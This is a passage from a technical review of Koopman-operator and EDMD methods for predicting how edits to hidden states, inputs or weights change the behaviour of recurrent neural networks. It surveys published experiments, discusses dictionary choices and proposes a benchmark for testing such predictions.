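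Recordings made without interventions can be enough if random noise drives the system. If each of the two units received its own noise at every step, they would not stay equal, and the fit would recover the true matrix. *Bridging the Gap between Koopmanism and Response Theory* (Zagli, Colbrook and colleagues, 2024) builds on the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which equates the average response to a small push with a correlation measured without the push. It applies EDMD to a single trajectory recorded without pushes and accurately predicts the responses of three small models, one of them a noisy system with two stable states. *A General Framework for Linking Free and Forced Fluctuations via Koopmanism* (Lucarini, Santos Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a noisy version of the chaotic Lorenz system. These predictions are averages over many states and apply to small pushes.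 They also require the system's states to have a smooth probability density, which is unlikely for a trained network that runs without noise.

### Adding perturbed runs to the fit

Including edited states in the data fixes this problem. In the two-unit example, adding the single pair (2, 1) → (1.8, 0.9) is enough to recover the true K. This takes little work in an artificial network, since one can add various δ to recorded states, run the network forward from the edited states, and pool the new pairs with the old ones.

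Recording several steps after each edit is better than recording just one, because the edited state may next move in another direction that the original recordings did not cover. A multi-step prediction would then fail even if its first step was right.

The edits should vary in size and sign. Suppose a unit has the value 0 and every edit adds 2 to it. The unit then takes only the values 0 and 2, where x² equals 2x, so the fit cannot separate the observables x and x² or predict what an edit of 1 would do. In general, separating the powers of one unit up to degree p takes at least p + 1 different values. The edits should also start from many different states, because otherwise the fit cannot learn how the effect depends on the starting state.

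If K is only an approximation, adding perturbed runs involves a trade-off. A thousand edited pairs among 60,000 natural ones have little influence on the least-squares solution, so one may want to give them more weight, at some cost to forecasts of natural runs. Alternatively, one can fit K to the differences between paired runs, minimising

Σ |(ψ(h̃′) − ψ(h′)) − K(ψ(h̃) − ψ(h))|²

This targets the one-step effect directly, and errors shared by both runs no longer matter. Either way, if the goal is to predict the effects of edits in directions and sizes that the fit has not seen, the test set should contain such edits.

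### When the hidden state is not recorded

Brain recordings contain only signals that depend on an underlying latent state, not the state itself. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) ask which interventions would reveal how this state evolves. In their models, the latent state follows xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ) + noise, and a function f turns it into the recorded signals. They represent f and g with neural networks instead of a linear propagator, but the limits they find come mainly from the data.

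Their theorem first covers undisturbed runs. It requires that f is smooth and never maps two latent states to the same signal, that the noise is Gaussian with a fixed covariance, and that the Jacobian of g is invertible at some state. Under these conditions, any other model of this kind that produces the same distribution of recordings has the latent state Mx + c, for some invertible matrix M and vector c. M may mix the coordinates, so pushing coordinate 1 can be a different intervention in two models that fit equally well.

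Interventions restrict M. The theorem assumes hard interventions, which clamp a latent coordinate by setting it to a chosen value, plus noise, and removing its dependence on the past. If a coordinate of the second model mixed a clamped coordinate with an unclamped one, it would still depend on the past and could not count as clamped, so the corresponding entries of M must be zero. If, for every pair of latent coordinates, some intervention clamps exactly one of them, M can only reorder and rescale the coordinates. The theorem also assumes that the latent states range over the whole space under every intervention. Real recordings cover only part of it, and Tolle and colleagues note that identification holds only in the region the training trajectories cover.

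They used a simulated system with two latent coordinates and two stable states to test how the design of the interventions affects prediction. They measured the correlation between the true latent trajectories and those predicted in a rollout, after aligning the coordinates. With 40 training runs of 20 seconds each, increasing the number of interventions from 0 to about 600 raised the correlation from near chance to near its maximum.

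With the number of pulses fixed, varying their amplitude between −3 and 3 worked better than repeating a single amplitude, by 1.86 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Irregular timing also worked better than regular timing, by 0.71 standard deviations, and regular pulses of constant amplitude did worst. The same trends appeared in two systems with linear dynamics.

Reconstruction accuracy, which measures how well the model reproduces signals it has already seen, stayed near its maximum even when the latent trajectories were wrong. Rollout accuracy followed the latent score closely, so it is the better guide when the true latent states are unknown.

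Tolle and colleagues also varied how hard the interventions were. The correlation reached 0.98 when pulses fully clamped the latent coordinate, but recovery was poor when pulses only added to it, as adding δ does. This is less of a problem for an artificial network whose hidden states are recorded directly, because there is no unknown mixing of coordinates to resolve, and one added push was enough in the two-unit example.

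The models also predicted responses to electrical stimulation in one epilepsy patient. At a site excluded from the training data, the nonlinear model's rollouts had a correlation of 0.71 with the recorded response, compared with 0.37 for a model with linear latent dynamics. The nearest training site was 3.5 mm away, so this result is weak evidence of accuracy at distant sites.

### Edits to the input

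There are two ways to predict the effect of replacing the input x with x̃ at one step. With access to the network, one can treat the replacement as an edit to the next hidden state, as before. The predicted effect after k steps is then

C Kᵏ⁻¹ (ψ(F(h, x̃)) − ψ(F(h, x)))

Predicting the effect without access to the network requires a fitted input matrix B, as in the DMDc model that *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* uses for an LSTM. The predicted effect of changing the input from x to x̃ is CKᵏ⁻¹B(x̃ − x), which doesn't depend on the network's state.

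The data can also fail to determine B. If every recording has zero input, any B fits. The same problem arises when inputs vary but depend entirely on the state, as when a network generates text by always choosing the likeliest word and reading it back in. Wu (2026), in *Control-Channel Informativity for Koopman EDMDc under Behavior-Policy Data*, simulates a one-variable system, x′ = 0.85x + 0.6u plus noise, whose input follows the rule u = −0.7x. In the data, x′ is 0.43x plus noise, so every pair of coefficients a and b with a − 0.7b = 0.43 fits equally well. The minimum-norm choice is a = 0.289 and b = −0.202, which has the wrong sign for the input's effect, since the true b is 0.6.

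Wu's remedy is dither, a small random signal added to the input. With 800 samples, the median errors were:

| Dither amplitude | Error on the recorded behaviour | Error under new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0199 | 1.08 |
| 0.03 | 0.0199 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.0198 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.0198 | 0.00125 |

The error on recorded behaviour does not reveal the problem. The error in b is proportional to 1/(ε√N), where ε is the dither amplitude and N the number of samples, so halving the dither requires four times as much data for the same error. To detect the problem in advance, Wu regresses the inputs on the lifted state and checks how much input variation is left. Large dictionaries are at a disadvantage here, because additional observables can explain more of the input and leave less variation.

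Perturbed runs help because they vary the input and take the system to new states. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, measured these benefits separately. They trained a neural network on 60 simulated systems, each with two stable states, and adapted it to new systems using as few as two measurements from each. The error in the predicted dynamics was 1.61 after training with varied inputs at ordinary states and 3.12 after training without input on the states that perturbed runs visit. Combining the two gave the lowest error. A model that already had the correct cubic formula needed no training on other systems, and was more accurate than the network once it had eight measurements.

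*Excitation of control-affine systems and Koopman error bounds* (2025) compares four ways of choosing inputs and finds that the choice also affects the accuracy of the fitted model. When inputs were chosen at random, raising the number of inputs to four improved the model considerably.

### Edits to the weights

After a weight edit, the old K can give the wrong decay times. Suppose a single unit follows h′ = 0.9h and an edit changes the weight to 0.95. The original K has an eigenvalue of 0.9, so it predicts that activity will decay to 1% of its starting value in 44 steps, but the edited unit takes 90 steps.

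For a small edit to the network, one can keep the old K and treat the change as a series of state edits. At each step, one computes ψ(F̃(h)) − ψ(F(h)) at the unedited state, where F̃ is again the edited network's rule, and propagates this difference with K. The sum of the propagated differences is the predicted effect. Starting from h = 1, this method predicts an effect of 0.194 after 10 steps, while the true effect is 0.250. After 50 steps it predicts 0.014 instead of 0.072, because every propagated difference still decays at the old rate. The response formula of Zagli and colleagues also covers small lasting changes to the rule, under the same conditions as before, and gives the change in averages instead of in a particular run.

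For larger edits, the straightforward solution is to record the edited network and fit a new K. To predict the effects of many weight edits, one could fit matrices at several settings and interpolate between them, but extrapolating beyond those settings is much harder. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, report that earlier models trained on many related systems usually need at least some retraining on data from a new regime. They attribute this to a mismatch between the models' structure and that of typical physical systems, and their modified models accurately predict new regimes without retraining. It is an open question whether the same modifications would work for weight edits to a trained recurrent network, since its weights need not enter the dynamics the way physical parameters do.

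## What has been shown on trained networks?

Koopman Analysis of Neural Networks (KANN) was probably the first Koopman analysis of a trained recurrent network. Naiman and Azencot posted it as a preprint in 2021, and the conference version is *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* (Naiman and Azencot, 2023). KANN essentially applies DMD to hidden states, with principal components as the coordinates. It was designed to explain what trained networks compute, not to predict the effects of edits, so its results are only indirectly relevant to interventions.

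### What the modes represent

The 256-unit GRU from the earlier sections classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 87% test accuracy. It has four slow modes, two of which form a complex pair. Previous work based on fixed points had found only one slow direction in such networks.

To find out what the slow modes do, Naiman and Azencot measured how strongly the hidden state projects onto each eigenvector as the network processes a review. The projection onto the first two eigenvectors rises at words like "amazing" and "special", while the projection onto the complex pair jumps at "mess", "waste" and "muddled". One of the faster modes responds to phrases such as "not bad" and "terribly wrong". They also applied the network's output layer to one group of slow modes at a time. In all 64 reviews, the first two modes gave a score below 0.5 and the complex pair gave a score above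 0.5. They concluded that the first two modes track positive words and the complex pair tracks negative words.

Across the test set, 62% of positive words and 74% of negative words coincided with a projection of at least 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. A plain recurrent network and an LSTM gave broadly similar figures. These percentages are hard to interpret because there is no corresponding figure for neutral words. A slow mode that rises at one positive word may stay high for the next ten words, whatever they are.

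In the second network, a 64-unit LSTM reads a heartbeat recording of 140 samples, and another LSTM reconstructs the recording from the final hidden state. Both were trained only on normal beats, so a poor reconstruction signals an abnormal beat. Naiman and Azencot took the final hidden states of 64 normal beats, kept only the part along one pair of eigenvectors, and ran the decoder on that part. Four pairs each reproduced a different landmark of the heartbeat: a dip near sample 3, the stretch from samples 35 to 75, the peak at sample 103, and a lower peak at sample 133. Principal components matched all four landmarks less closely.

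In this experiment, Naiman and Azencot edited a hidden state and then ran the real decoder. They compared the result with the shape of a heartbeat, not with a forecast from K, so the experiment doesn't test whether K predicts the effects of edits.

Modes can look meaningful even when the matrix predicts badly. In one check on the film reviews, Naiman and Azencot replaced the data-driven basis with a Fourier basis. The one-step error rose from 0.0347 to 0.973, on a scale where always predicting a hidden state of zero scores 1. The largest eigenvalues still differed from the original ones by only 0.02 on average, and the modes still highlighted positive words. (For the decay times of slow modes, 0.02 is a large difference.)

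### How good are the forecasts?

Naiman and Azencot measured the squared length of the prediction error divided by the squared length of the true state, and averaged this ratio over all steps and sequences. The square root of the average gives a typical error as a share of the state's length:

| Network | Task | Reported error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-unit LSTM | Heartbeats | 0.0056 | 7.5% |
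| 48-unit network | Remembering three digits | 0.021 | 14% |
| 256-unit GRU | Film reviews | 0.095 | 31% |

All three errors are for one-step predictions from true states, not rollouts.

It is hard to say whether 31% is good without a persistence baseline, the forecast of no change mentioned earlier. On its own training data, a full least-squares fit can't have a larger total squared error than persistence, because it minimizes that error over all matrices, including the identity. But its error may be only slightly smaller. On the film reviews, K's error of 0.095 would be a 5% improvement if persistence had an error of 0.10, and an 81% improvement if persistence had an error of 0.5. Naiman and Azencot report no persistence baseline for the film reviews or the heartbeats in the main text or appendices.

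Padding makes this a bigger problem for the film reviews. Every sequence has 1,000 steps, but Naiman and Azencot report that fewer than 2% of the reviews reach 800 words. Nearly every sequence contains at least 200 steps of identical, empty input, during which the hidden state probably changes little. These steps are easy to predict, so they lower the average error. If half of all steps were padding and K predicted them perfectly, the error on actual words would be 0.19, or 44% of the state's length. The slowest modes may also describe how the network behaves during padding more than how it retains information about words.

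For film reviews, outputs computed from K's one-step forecasts of the final state gave the same classification as the network's own outputs in more than 99% of cases. This agreement is less impressive than it seems, because each forecast starts from a state that already reflects almost the whole review. If padding follows the review, the network processed the last word long before that state, and if padding precedes the review, only the last word is missing, which rarely reverses the classification. Persistence, which predicts that the state will not change, would probably agree with the network almost as often.

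For heartbeats, K and the network agreed over 97% of the time, meaning that both reconstruction errors fell on the same side of the threshold for an abnormal beat. All 145 beats in this test were normal. The network classifies 98.6% of its test beats correctly, so labeling every beat normal might have matched the network about as often as K did.

The best evidence comes from the 48-unit network, which reads three digits, waits 30 steps and then reproduces them. Here Naiman and Azencot did use a rollout, giving K the true states for the three digits and letting it predict the remaining 33 or so states on its own. The output layer was still more than 80% accurate when applied to these predictions. They apparently fitted and tested K on the same 32 sequences, which probably inflates the accuracy somewhat.

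In the same experiment, Naiman and Azencot compared K with a linear model built from the Jacobian at a fixed point. This Jacobian was almost the identity matrix and blank inputs are zeros, so the model predicted almost no change while the network waited, much as a persistence baseline would. Its accuracy was zero until nearly all the true states were available. K therefore captured movement that persistence misses, at least in this network.

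KANN discards the inputs, which does little harm in the digit task because every sequence has the same inputs at the same times after the third digit. In film reviews, the inputs vary from one review to another. When the GRU reads "not bad and very good", its position along the first principal component is −0.44 after "and" and 0.81 after "very". If the fourth word had been "not", the state would have moved to a different position, but K predicts the same next state for either word.

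This can still matter for interventions in a GRU. Anything the words add to the hidden state is the same with and without the edit, so it cancels, but the words also control gates, which determine how quickly the edit fades. Suppose an edit shrinks by 10% at every word and not at all during padding, and that 80% of the recorded steps are padding. A fit that averages over all steps would multiply the edit by about 0.98 at each step. After 20 words, the model would predict that 67% of the edit remains, when the true figure is 12%. The wrong factor would add only about 0.002 to the one-step error in the table above.

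*Course Correcting Koopman Representations* (2023) tests longer forecasts by training autoencoders on simulated walking and hopping robots. The autoencoders learn both the lift and the map back to the state. On one hopping dataset, periodically converting the forecast back to a state and lifting it again reduced the mean squared error over 300 steps from 0.353, in a plain rollout, to 0.012. On another dataset, the plain rollout diverged. Lifting again helps because repeated multiplication by K can produce vectors that don't correspond to any state. But it also makes the forecast nonlinear, so one can no longer compute Kᵏ once and reuse it for every edit.

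### Direct edits to recurrent networks

Other researchers have edited recurrent networks and rerun them, but without a Koopman model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which jump at random between a few discrete states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The main networks have 150 units and receive random noise as input. Without noise, their activity settles at a single fixed point. With noise, in the simplest case, it circulates between two regions where it moves slowly, and the network tends to emit a different symbol in each region.

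Six units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, start the jumps between the two regions. While the network stays in one region, the summed input to these units is below zero, so they output nothing. When noise pushes the input above zero, the units become active and drive the network to the other region.

To test this explanation, Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons or doubled their activity. They started the edited and unedited runs from the same state and gave them identical noise for 60 steps. Silencing the kick neurons kept the network in its current region, while doubling their activity made it overshoot the other region. The network kept switching when they manipulated control neurons instead.

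The edited and unedited runs need to have the same noise. Torre and colleagues also started many unedited runs from one state in a slow region, each with different noise, and some jumped to the other region while others stayed. If the edited and unedited runs had different noise, one could easily mistake such a jump for an effect of the edit.

The kick neurons are also hard for linear models to capture. A push that leaves their input below zero doesn't change their output, but a slightly larger push can send the network to the other region. Plain DMD predicts that doubling an edit doubles its effect, so it can't predict both outcomes correctly.

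Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, edited the hidden state of a GRU that controls an agent in a maze. The agent sees only the nine squares around it and keeps its hidden state between repeated attempts to find a goal. It usually explores for about 250 steps before settling on a good route. When Li and colleagues gave it the hidden state of an agent that had already solved the maze, it settled after about 50 steps.

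They then asked which part of the hidden state was responsible. Canonical correlation analysis, a method that finds the combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly, gave them the directions in the hidden state most closely related to the agent's route. They edited the transplanted state in two ways:

| Hidden state at the start | Typical steps until the agent settles |
|---|---|
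| Ordinary start, no memory | 250 |
| Complete state from a solved run | 50 |
| Leading shared directions kept, the rest randomised | 50 |
| Leading shared directions randomised, the rest kept | 250 |

The agent needs only the leading directions to find the route quickly. This is encouraging for linear propagators because it suggests that a model could leave out much of the hidden state. But the directions come from correlations with behaviour, not from the dynamics, and Li and colleagues did not check whether these directions span an invariant subspace.

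To see what happens to tiny perturbations once the agent has settled into a routine, they also ran pairs of simulations that differed slightly at the start and measured how quickly the distance between them grew or shrank over 1,000 steps. The distance generally shrank in trained networks and grew in random ones. So tiny edits fade in the same kind of network where replacing the whole state saves 200 steps of exploration. A model tested only on tiny edits could score well by predicting that every effect disappears.

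In the maze, an edited agent takes different actions and then sees different squares, so its inputs no longer match those of the unedited run. To predict the edit's effect, a linear propagator would have to include the agent's position and the maze as well as the hidden state. Li and colleagues treat the agent and its environment as one system for this reason.

### Accurate states with inaccurate dynamics

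A model can describe a system's states accurately and still be wrong about how they change. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (Zang, Hao and Cai, 2026) demonstrates this with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, whose equations are known. The model describes how a nerve cell's voltage depends on three hidden variables, called gates. Each gate moves towards a target that depends on the voltage, and the gate called m moves fastest.

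Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings of current and voltage, and trained models on them without giving them the gate values. After training, they fitted a map from each model's internal state and the voltage to the true gate values. They used this map to convert the rate of change of the model's state into a rate of change for each gate, and compared the result with the rate given by the true equations. The table shows the results for the gate m when the experimenter controls the voltage. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

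| Internal dimensions | R² for m from voltage alone | R² for m from voltage and internal state | R² for m's rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The first column of scores gives a baseline. The voltage alone already gives an R² of 0.976, so an R² of 0.99 does not prove that the model discovered the gate. The last column shows that the models' estimates of how the gate moves were mostly wrong, even at points where their estimates of its value were almost perfect.

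When Zang and colleagues applied the same procedure to known, correct coordinates, R² for the rate of change was 0.995 in one case and 0.970 in another, so the comparison itself did not cause the problem.

This is partly because m is fast. If a gate approaches its target with a time constant τ, an error e in its value changes its expected rate of change by e/τ. With τ = 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in the gate changes that rate by 0.1 per millisecond. The model's rate can also be wrong for the state it has inferred, and this error may add to the first or partly cancel it.

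Zang and colleagues also trained two versions of an autoencoder that learns equations for its internal state, one with the experimenter's command as an input and one without. On new types of experiment, both recovered the gates about equally well, with an R² of 0.735 with the input and 0.740 without. But when the voltage was controlled, R² for the rate of change was 0.628 with the input and −0.124 without, which is worse than predicting the average.

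None of these models was a linear propagator, and a researcher who records hidden states directly doesn't have to infer them. The result is still relevant to KANN because its matrix also ignores the input. KANN's modes match positive and negative words, which is evidence about what the hidden state represents but little evidence about where the state would go after an edit.

### A fair test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have checked a Koopman model's predictions of intervention effects by rerunning a trained recurrent network with the intervention applied. Zagli and colleagues checked predicted responses only for small physical models.

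The closest work is on the layers of feedforward networks. *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (Aswani, Jabari and Shafique, 2026) uses DMD to treat layers as linear operations. *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* (2025) fits a linear model to how activity changes from layer to layer, then edits the model so that it forgets one class of a classification task, such as one handwritten digit. This shows that the linear model is easy to edit, but testing its predictions would require making the corresponding edit in the original network and comparing the results.

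The same comparison would be straightforward for a recurrent network. For each edit, one would take a hidden state from a test sequence not used in the fit, save it with the remaining inputs, and run the network from that state with and without δ. If the network uses random noise, both runs need the same noise. For an agent in an environment, one can first replay the original observations to both runs and then, as a separate test, let the edited agent act freely.

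The edits should include directions not used in the fit, such as single units, random directions and differences between two natural hidden states. Along each direction, there should be positive and negative edits, ranging in size from about 1% of the typical distance between natural states to the full distance or more. This range would cover the tiny perturbations that fade in the maze agent and the large changes that alter its behaviour. Each size should have its own score.

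Predicting 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 steps ahead would show whether errors accumulate. For text, the test should stop where the review ends or measure the error on padding separately.

The main score would be the relative effect error from the previous section. Several simple predictions provide the comparison:

| Baseline | Predicted effect after k steps |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0 |
| Persistence | δ |
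| Uniform decay | aₖδ, with one fitted number aₖ for each horizon |
| Plain DMD | CKᵏδ |

Persistence, which predicts that the effect of the edit stays constant, is a strong baseline at short horizons and a weak one at long horizons. If an effect shrinks by 5% per step, persistence has a relative error of 5% after one step and 67% after ten. From the 14th step, it is worse than predicting no effect. A uniform decay baseline handles both short and long horizons with one fitted number, so a matrix with thousands of entries should beat it. Comparing against plain DMD shows whether nonlinear observables are worth adding.

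The test should cover two versions of each Koopman model, one fitted to natural runs alone and one fitted to natural and perturbed runs together. If only the second does well, the problem was probably the data used to fit the first. If neither does well, the more likely cause is the dictionary or the inputs that the model leaves out.

A modern graphics processor can complete all the edited runs in seconds. Using 100 starting states, 20 directions, five sizes and both signs gives 20,000 runs. For the 256-unit GRU, running each for 100 steps takes about 590 billion multiplications in total.

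Since one use of K is to shortlist edits from a large set, the test should also check how well K ranks them. One could take the 100 edits that K predicts will change the output most and count how many are among the 100 that actually do. A model might do well on this measure even if its predicted effects have sizeable errors. With 20,000 edits, a random shortlist of 100 would contain 0.5 correct edits on average.

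## Which observables should the operator act on?

KANN's principal components are linear in the hidden state, so its matrix can't predict effects that depend on where an edit happens. A larger dictionary usually comes closer to an invariant subspace, but it needs more data to fit and more work to evaluate for every edit. For a 256-unit network, the sizes are:

| Dictionary | Observables | Entries in K |
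|---|---|---|
| 20 principal components | 20 | 400 |
| The same 20 with all their squares and products | 230 | 52,900 |
| All 256 units | 256 | 65,536 |
| The units and 1,000 random features | 1,256 | 1.6 million |
| The present state and nine earlier ones | 2,560 | 6.6 million |
| Monomials of degree one and two | 33,152 | 1.1 billion |
| Monomials up to degree three | 2,862,208 | 8.2 trillion |

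### Units, principal components and polynomials

The raw units require no extra computation, and it makes sense to keep them in a larger dictionary because C then only has to select them.

Principal components are the directions in which the recorded states vary most. Keeping only the first few makes the model smaller but, like any truncation, can drop a direction that matters for predicting an intervention's effect. Suppose two coordinates follow x′ = 0.9x + 2y and y′ = 0.5y. In the recordings they are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 for x and 0.01 for y. The first principal component is x, which explains 99.99% of the variance. Dropping y adds an error of about 0.02 to one-step forecasts of x. But adding 0.5 to y raises x by 1 at the next step, and the reduced model predicts no effect.

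One can avoid this by keeping the directions one plans to edit, whatever their variance, along with the directions the output layer uses. An output score is usually a weighted sum v·h of the unit activations. Adding it as an observable does not change a plain least-squares fit that already includes every unit, but it preserves the score if the fit drops some components. An output probability is a nonlinear function of the score, so it is a new observable even when the fit includes every unit. The probability barely changes when it is near 0 or 1, so the score is usually the better target.

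Polynomials are the simplest nonlinear observables, but there are too many of them. With 256 units, there are 256 squares and 32,640 products of two different units, for a total of 33,152 monomials including the units themselves. K would take up 8.8 gigabytes in double precision, and Naiman and Azencot's 63,936 pairs would provide fewer than two per observable.

Multiplying together separate functions of each coordinate takes even more computation. *Residual-Guided Dictionary Learning for Spectrally Accurate Koopman Approximation* (Coote and Colbrook, 2026) uses ten Chebyshev polynomials per coordinate as a benchmark for a two-variable oscillator, which gives 100 products. With 256 units, ten per coordinate would give 10²⁵⁶ products.

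Polynomials can also grow rapidly outside the recorded range. The ninth-degree Chebyshev polynomial, the highest in that benchmark, stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 but equals 2,889 at 1.5. An edit that pushes a unit moderately out of range can therefore make the predicted effect far too large.

### Radial functions and kernels

A radial function such as exp(−|h − c|²/2w²) equals 1 at its centre c and falls towards 0 over a distance set by w. A few hundred recorded states can serve as centres, so the size of the dictionary doesn't depend on the number of units. Unlike polynomials, radial functions are all close to 0 when an edit moves the state far from every centre, so the model forecasts nearly the same future for every such edit.

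A kernel is a function k(a, b) that equals the dot product of two lifted states, ψ(a)·ψ(b), but doesn't require computing ψ. For two units, an example is

(1 + a·b)² = 1 + 2a₁b₁ + 2a₂b₂ + a₁²b₁² + a₂²b₂² + 2a₁a₂b₁b₂

This is the dot product of (1, √2a₁, √2a₂, a₁², a₂², √2a₁a₂) with the same vector for b. For 256 units, computing the left side takes 257 multiplications, although the lifted vectors have 33,153 entries, counting the constant. Some kernels, such as the Gaussian exp(−|a − b|²/(2w²)), correspond to infinitely many observables.

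EDMD needs only dot products. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (Herwig, Colbrook and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which starts from two M × M matrices, with M again the number of pairs. One contains the kernel values between recorded states, and the other contains those between recorded states and next states. An eigendecomposition of the first matrix gives the leading r directions in the lifted space, and the second matrix gives an r × r propagator on them. If r is as large as the data allow, this loses nothing compared with a minimum-norm EDMD fit, because that fit also ignores everything outside the span of the lifted recordings.

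Memory and computation now depend on the amount of data. With 63,936 pairs, each matrix has 4.1 billion entries and takes up 33 gigabytes. Predicting the effect of an edit also requires evaluating the kernel between the edited state and every recorded state, which takes about 16 million multiplications. Rerunning the network for 100 steps takes 6.6 million, so the model would be slower than the network it replaces. With a subset of 2,000 recorded states, each edit takes about half a million multiplications.

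### Features from the network's own nonlinearity

Random Fourier features, which are cosines of randomly weighted sums, approximate a Gaussian kernel without storing the recordings. *Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability* (Sakata, Miyauchi and Kawahara, 2026) used them as a baseline for learned encoders on six chaotic systems. On the three-variable Rössler system, 480 random features gave a median error 1.46 times lower than the best encoder of the same size. On the forty-variable Lorenz-96 system, their forecasts exceeded the error threshold almost immediately at every size. This suggests they may also forecast poorly for networks whose hidden states vary in many directions.

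For a recurrent network, a more natural choice is tanh(w·h + b), which has the same form as the network's own units. *Koopman-informed recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses such features to build a recurrent network without gradient descent. For each feature, Bolager, Čukarska and colleagues sample two recorded states and point w from one to the other, so that the feature changes along a direction in which the data vary. They favour pairs whose next states are far apart relative to the distance between the states themselves. EDMD then gives K, another regression gives the map C back to the state, and a second set of features represents the input. The model maps back to the state and lifts it again at every step, so it is an ordinary recurrent network with the product CK as its outer weights.

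One can take the features from the trained network itself. Suppose its rule is h′ = tanh(Wh + b), with a constant input absorbed into b. If the dictionary contains both h and tanh(Wh + b), the second term is the next value of the first. The predicted effect after one step is then exact for an edit of any size at any state, and errors start at the second step. Adding the state two steps ahead makes the prediction exact for two steps, and so on. But computing these observables means running the network, so a dictionary that included states up to 100 steps ahead would require simulating all 100 steps. One or two steps may be a good compromise for long horizons. The same approach works for a GRU or LSTM, whose next state contains products of gates and signals that a generic dictionary would have to approximate.

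Features built from tanh also level off under large edits, as the network's own units do, so they avoid the explosive growth of polynomials.

### Delayed copies of the state

Delay embedding stacks the present measurement with several earlier ones. It helps when the recordings don't contain the full state, because past measurements can supply some of the missing information. In *SKOLR*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) show that a Koopman model of delayed measurements, with a suitably structured matrix, is equivalent to a linear recurrent network. They use this equivalence to forecast electricity use, traffic and weather.

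After an edit, the stacked vector contains an edited present value and unedited past values, a combination that never occurs in natural runs. For example, if a single unit follows h′ = 0.9h and the vector includes one delayed copy, the present value in every natural recording is 0.9 times the previous one. A prediction a × (present) + b × (previous) is therefore perfect whenever 0.9a + b = 0.81, and the minimum-norm solution is a = 0.40 and b = 0.45. If an edit adds 1 to the present value, the model with these coefficients predicts that the next value will rise by 0.40, when it actually rises by 0.9.

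Adding one perturbed pair to the training data fixes this example, provided the pair's delayed copy keeps the value from before the edit. Another fix is to run the real network after the edit until the stacked vector contains only states from the edit onward. Sakata and colleagues stacked 30 consecutive samples for one of their systems. A stack that long would require running the network for 29 steps before the forecast could start. If the full hidden state is available, delays are rarely worth using, because the present state and the future inputs already determine what happens next.

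### Learned encoders

Instead of choosing observables by hand, one can train a neural network, the encoder, to compute ψ. A second network, the decoder D, maps the lifted state back to the hidden state. The usual loss is a weighted sum of some or all of these terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| \|h − D(ψ(h))\|² | Reconstruction of the current state |
| \|ψ(h′) − Kψ(h)\|² | One-step prediction in the lifted space |
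| \|hₜ₊ₖ − D(Kᵏψ(hₜ))\|² | Forecast of the state k steps later |

As Sakata and colleagues point out, an encoder can make the second term, the prediction error, zero by outputting the same vector for every state. Requiring reconstruction rules this out because a decoder can't recover different states from the same vector. Including the state's coordinates in the dictionary also works. Even with reconstruction, the encoder can shrink its outputs tenfold and the decoder can scale them back up, which reduces the second term by a factor of 100 without improving the forecasts. Normalising the observables prevents this.

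Reconstruction also has the same weakness as principal components. In the earlier example, losing y would add only 0.0001 to the mean squared error, so an encoder trained to minimize that error may discard y.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Information Shapes Koopman Representation*, treat this as a trade-off between predictability and variety. Their loss rewards mutual information between lifted states at nearby times, which measures how much one state reveals about another. This favours slow modes. Too much weight on it makes the encoder concentrate on a few modes, so the loss also rewards the von Neumann entropy of the lifted states:

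S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction of the lifted states, and exp(S) is the effective number of dimensions. It is 4 when four directions have equal variance and 1.18 when their shares are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%.

They compared the method with an ordinary Koopman autoencoder and several other models. The normalised errors 50 steps ahead were:

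| System | Koopman autoencoder | Best other model | With the information terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Vortices behind a cylinder | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Global weather | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

In an experiment with images of a pendulum, the lifted states learned without the entropy term kept the pendulum's angle but mostly lost its velocity. Such a model would predict almost no effect from a push that changes only the velocity. The loss also discourages the encoder from keeping information that fades quickly, which is reasonable for long forecasts but may hurt predictions of an edit's effects in the first few steps. Cheng and colleagues did not test the method on the hidden states of a recurrent network.

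To predict the effect of an edit with a nonlinear decoder, one has to decode the edited and unedited forecasts separately and then subtract. One also can't compute a single row vector for an output score and reuse it for every edit. A linear map back to the state avoids both problems, though it may require more observables.

### Checking for spurious eigenvalues

The simplest check on a dictionary is its closure error, the size of the remainder r(h) on held-out pairs. One computes this error for each observable and divides it by the size of that observable's next value. A large error in one observable matters little if that observable has almost no influence on the output of interest under K.

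A small closure error doesn't guarantee correct eigenvalues. K has as many eigenvalues as observables, counting repeats, and some may be spurious, meaning they don't correspond to anything in the Koopman operator. Coote and Colbrook fitted 36 Hermite functions, which are polynomials multiplied by a bell curve, to an undamped oscillator. The squared one-step error was only 0.5%. All true eigenvalues of this system have absolute value 1, but several fitted ones were smaller. In those modes, the model would predict that the effect of a push fades, when it actually lasts forever. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) notes that EDMD can also miss parts of the operator's spectrum.

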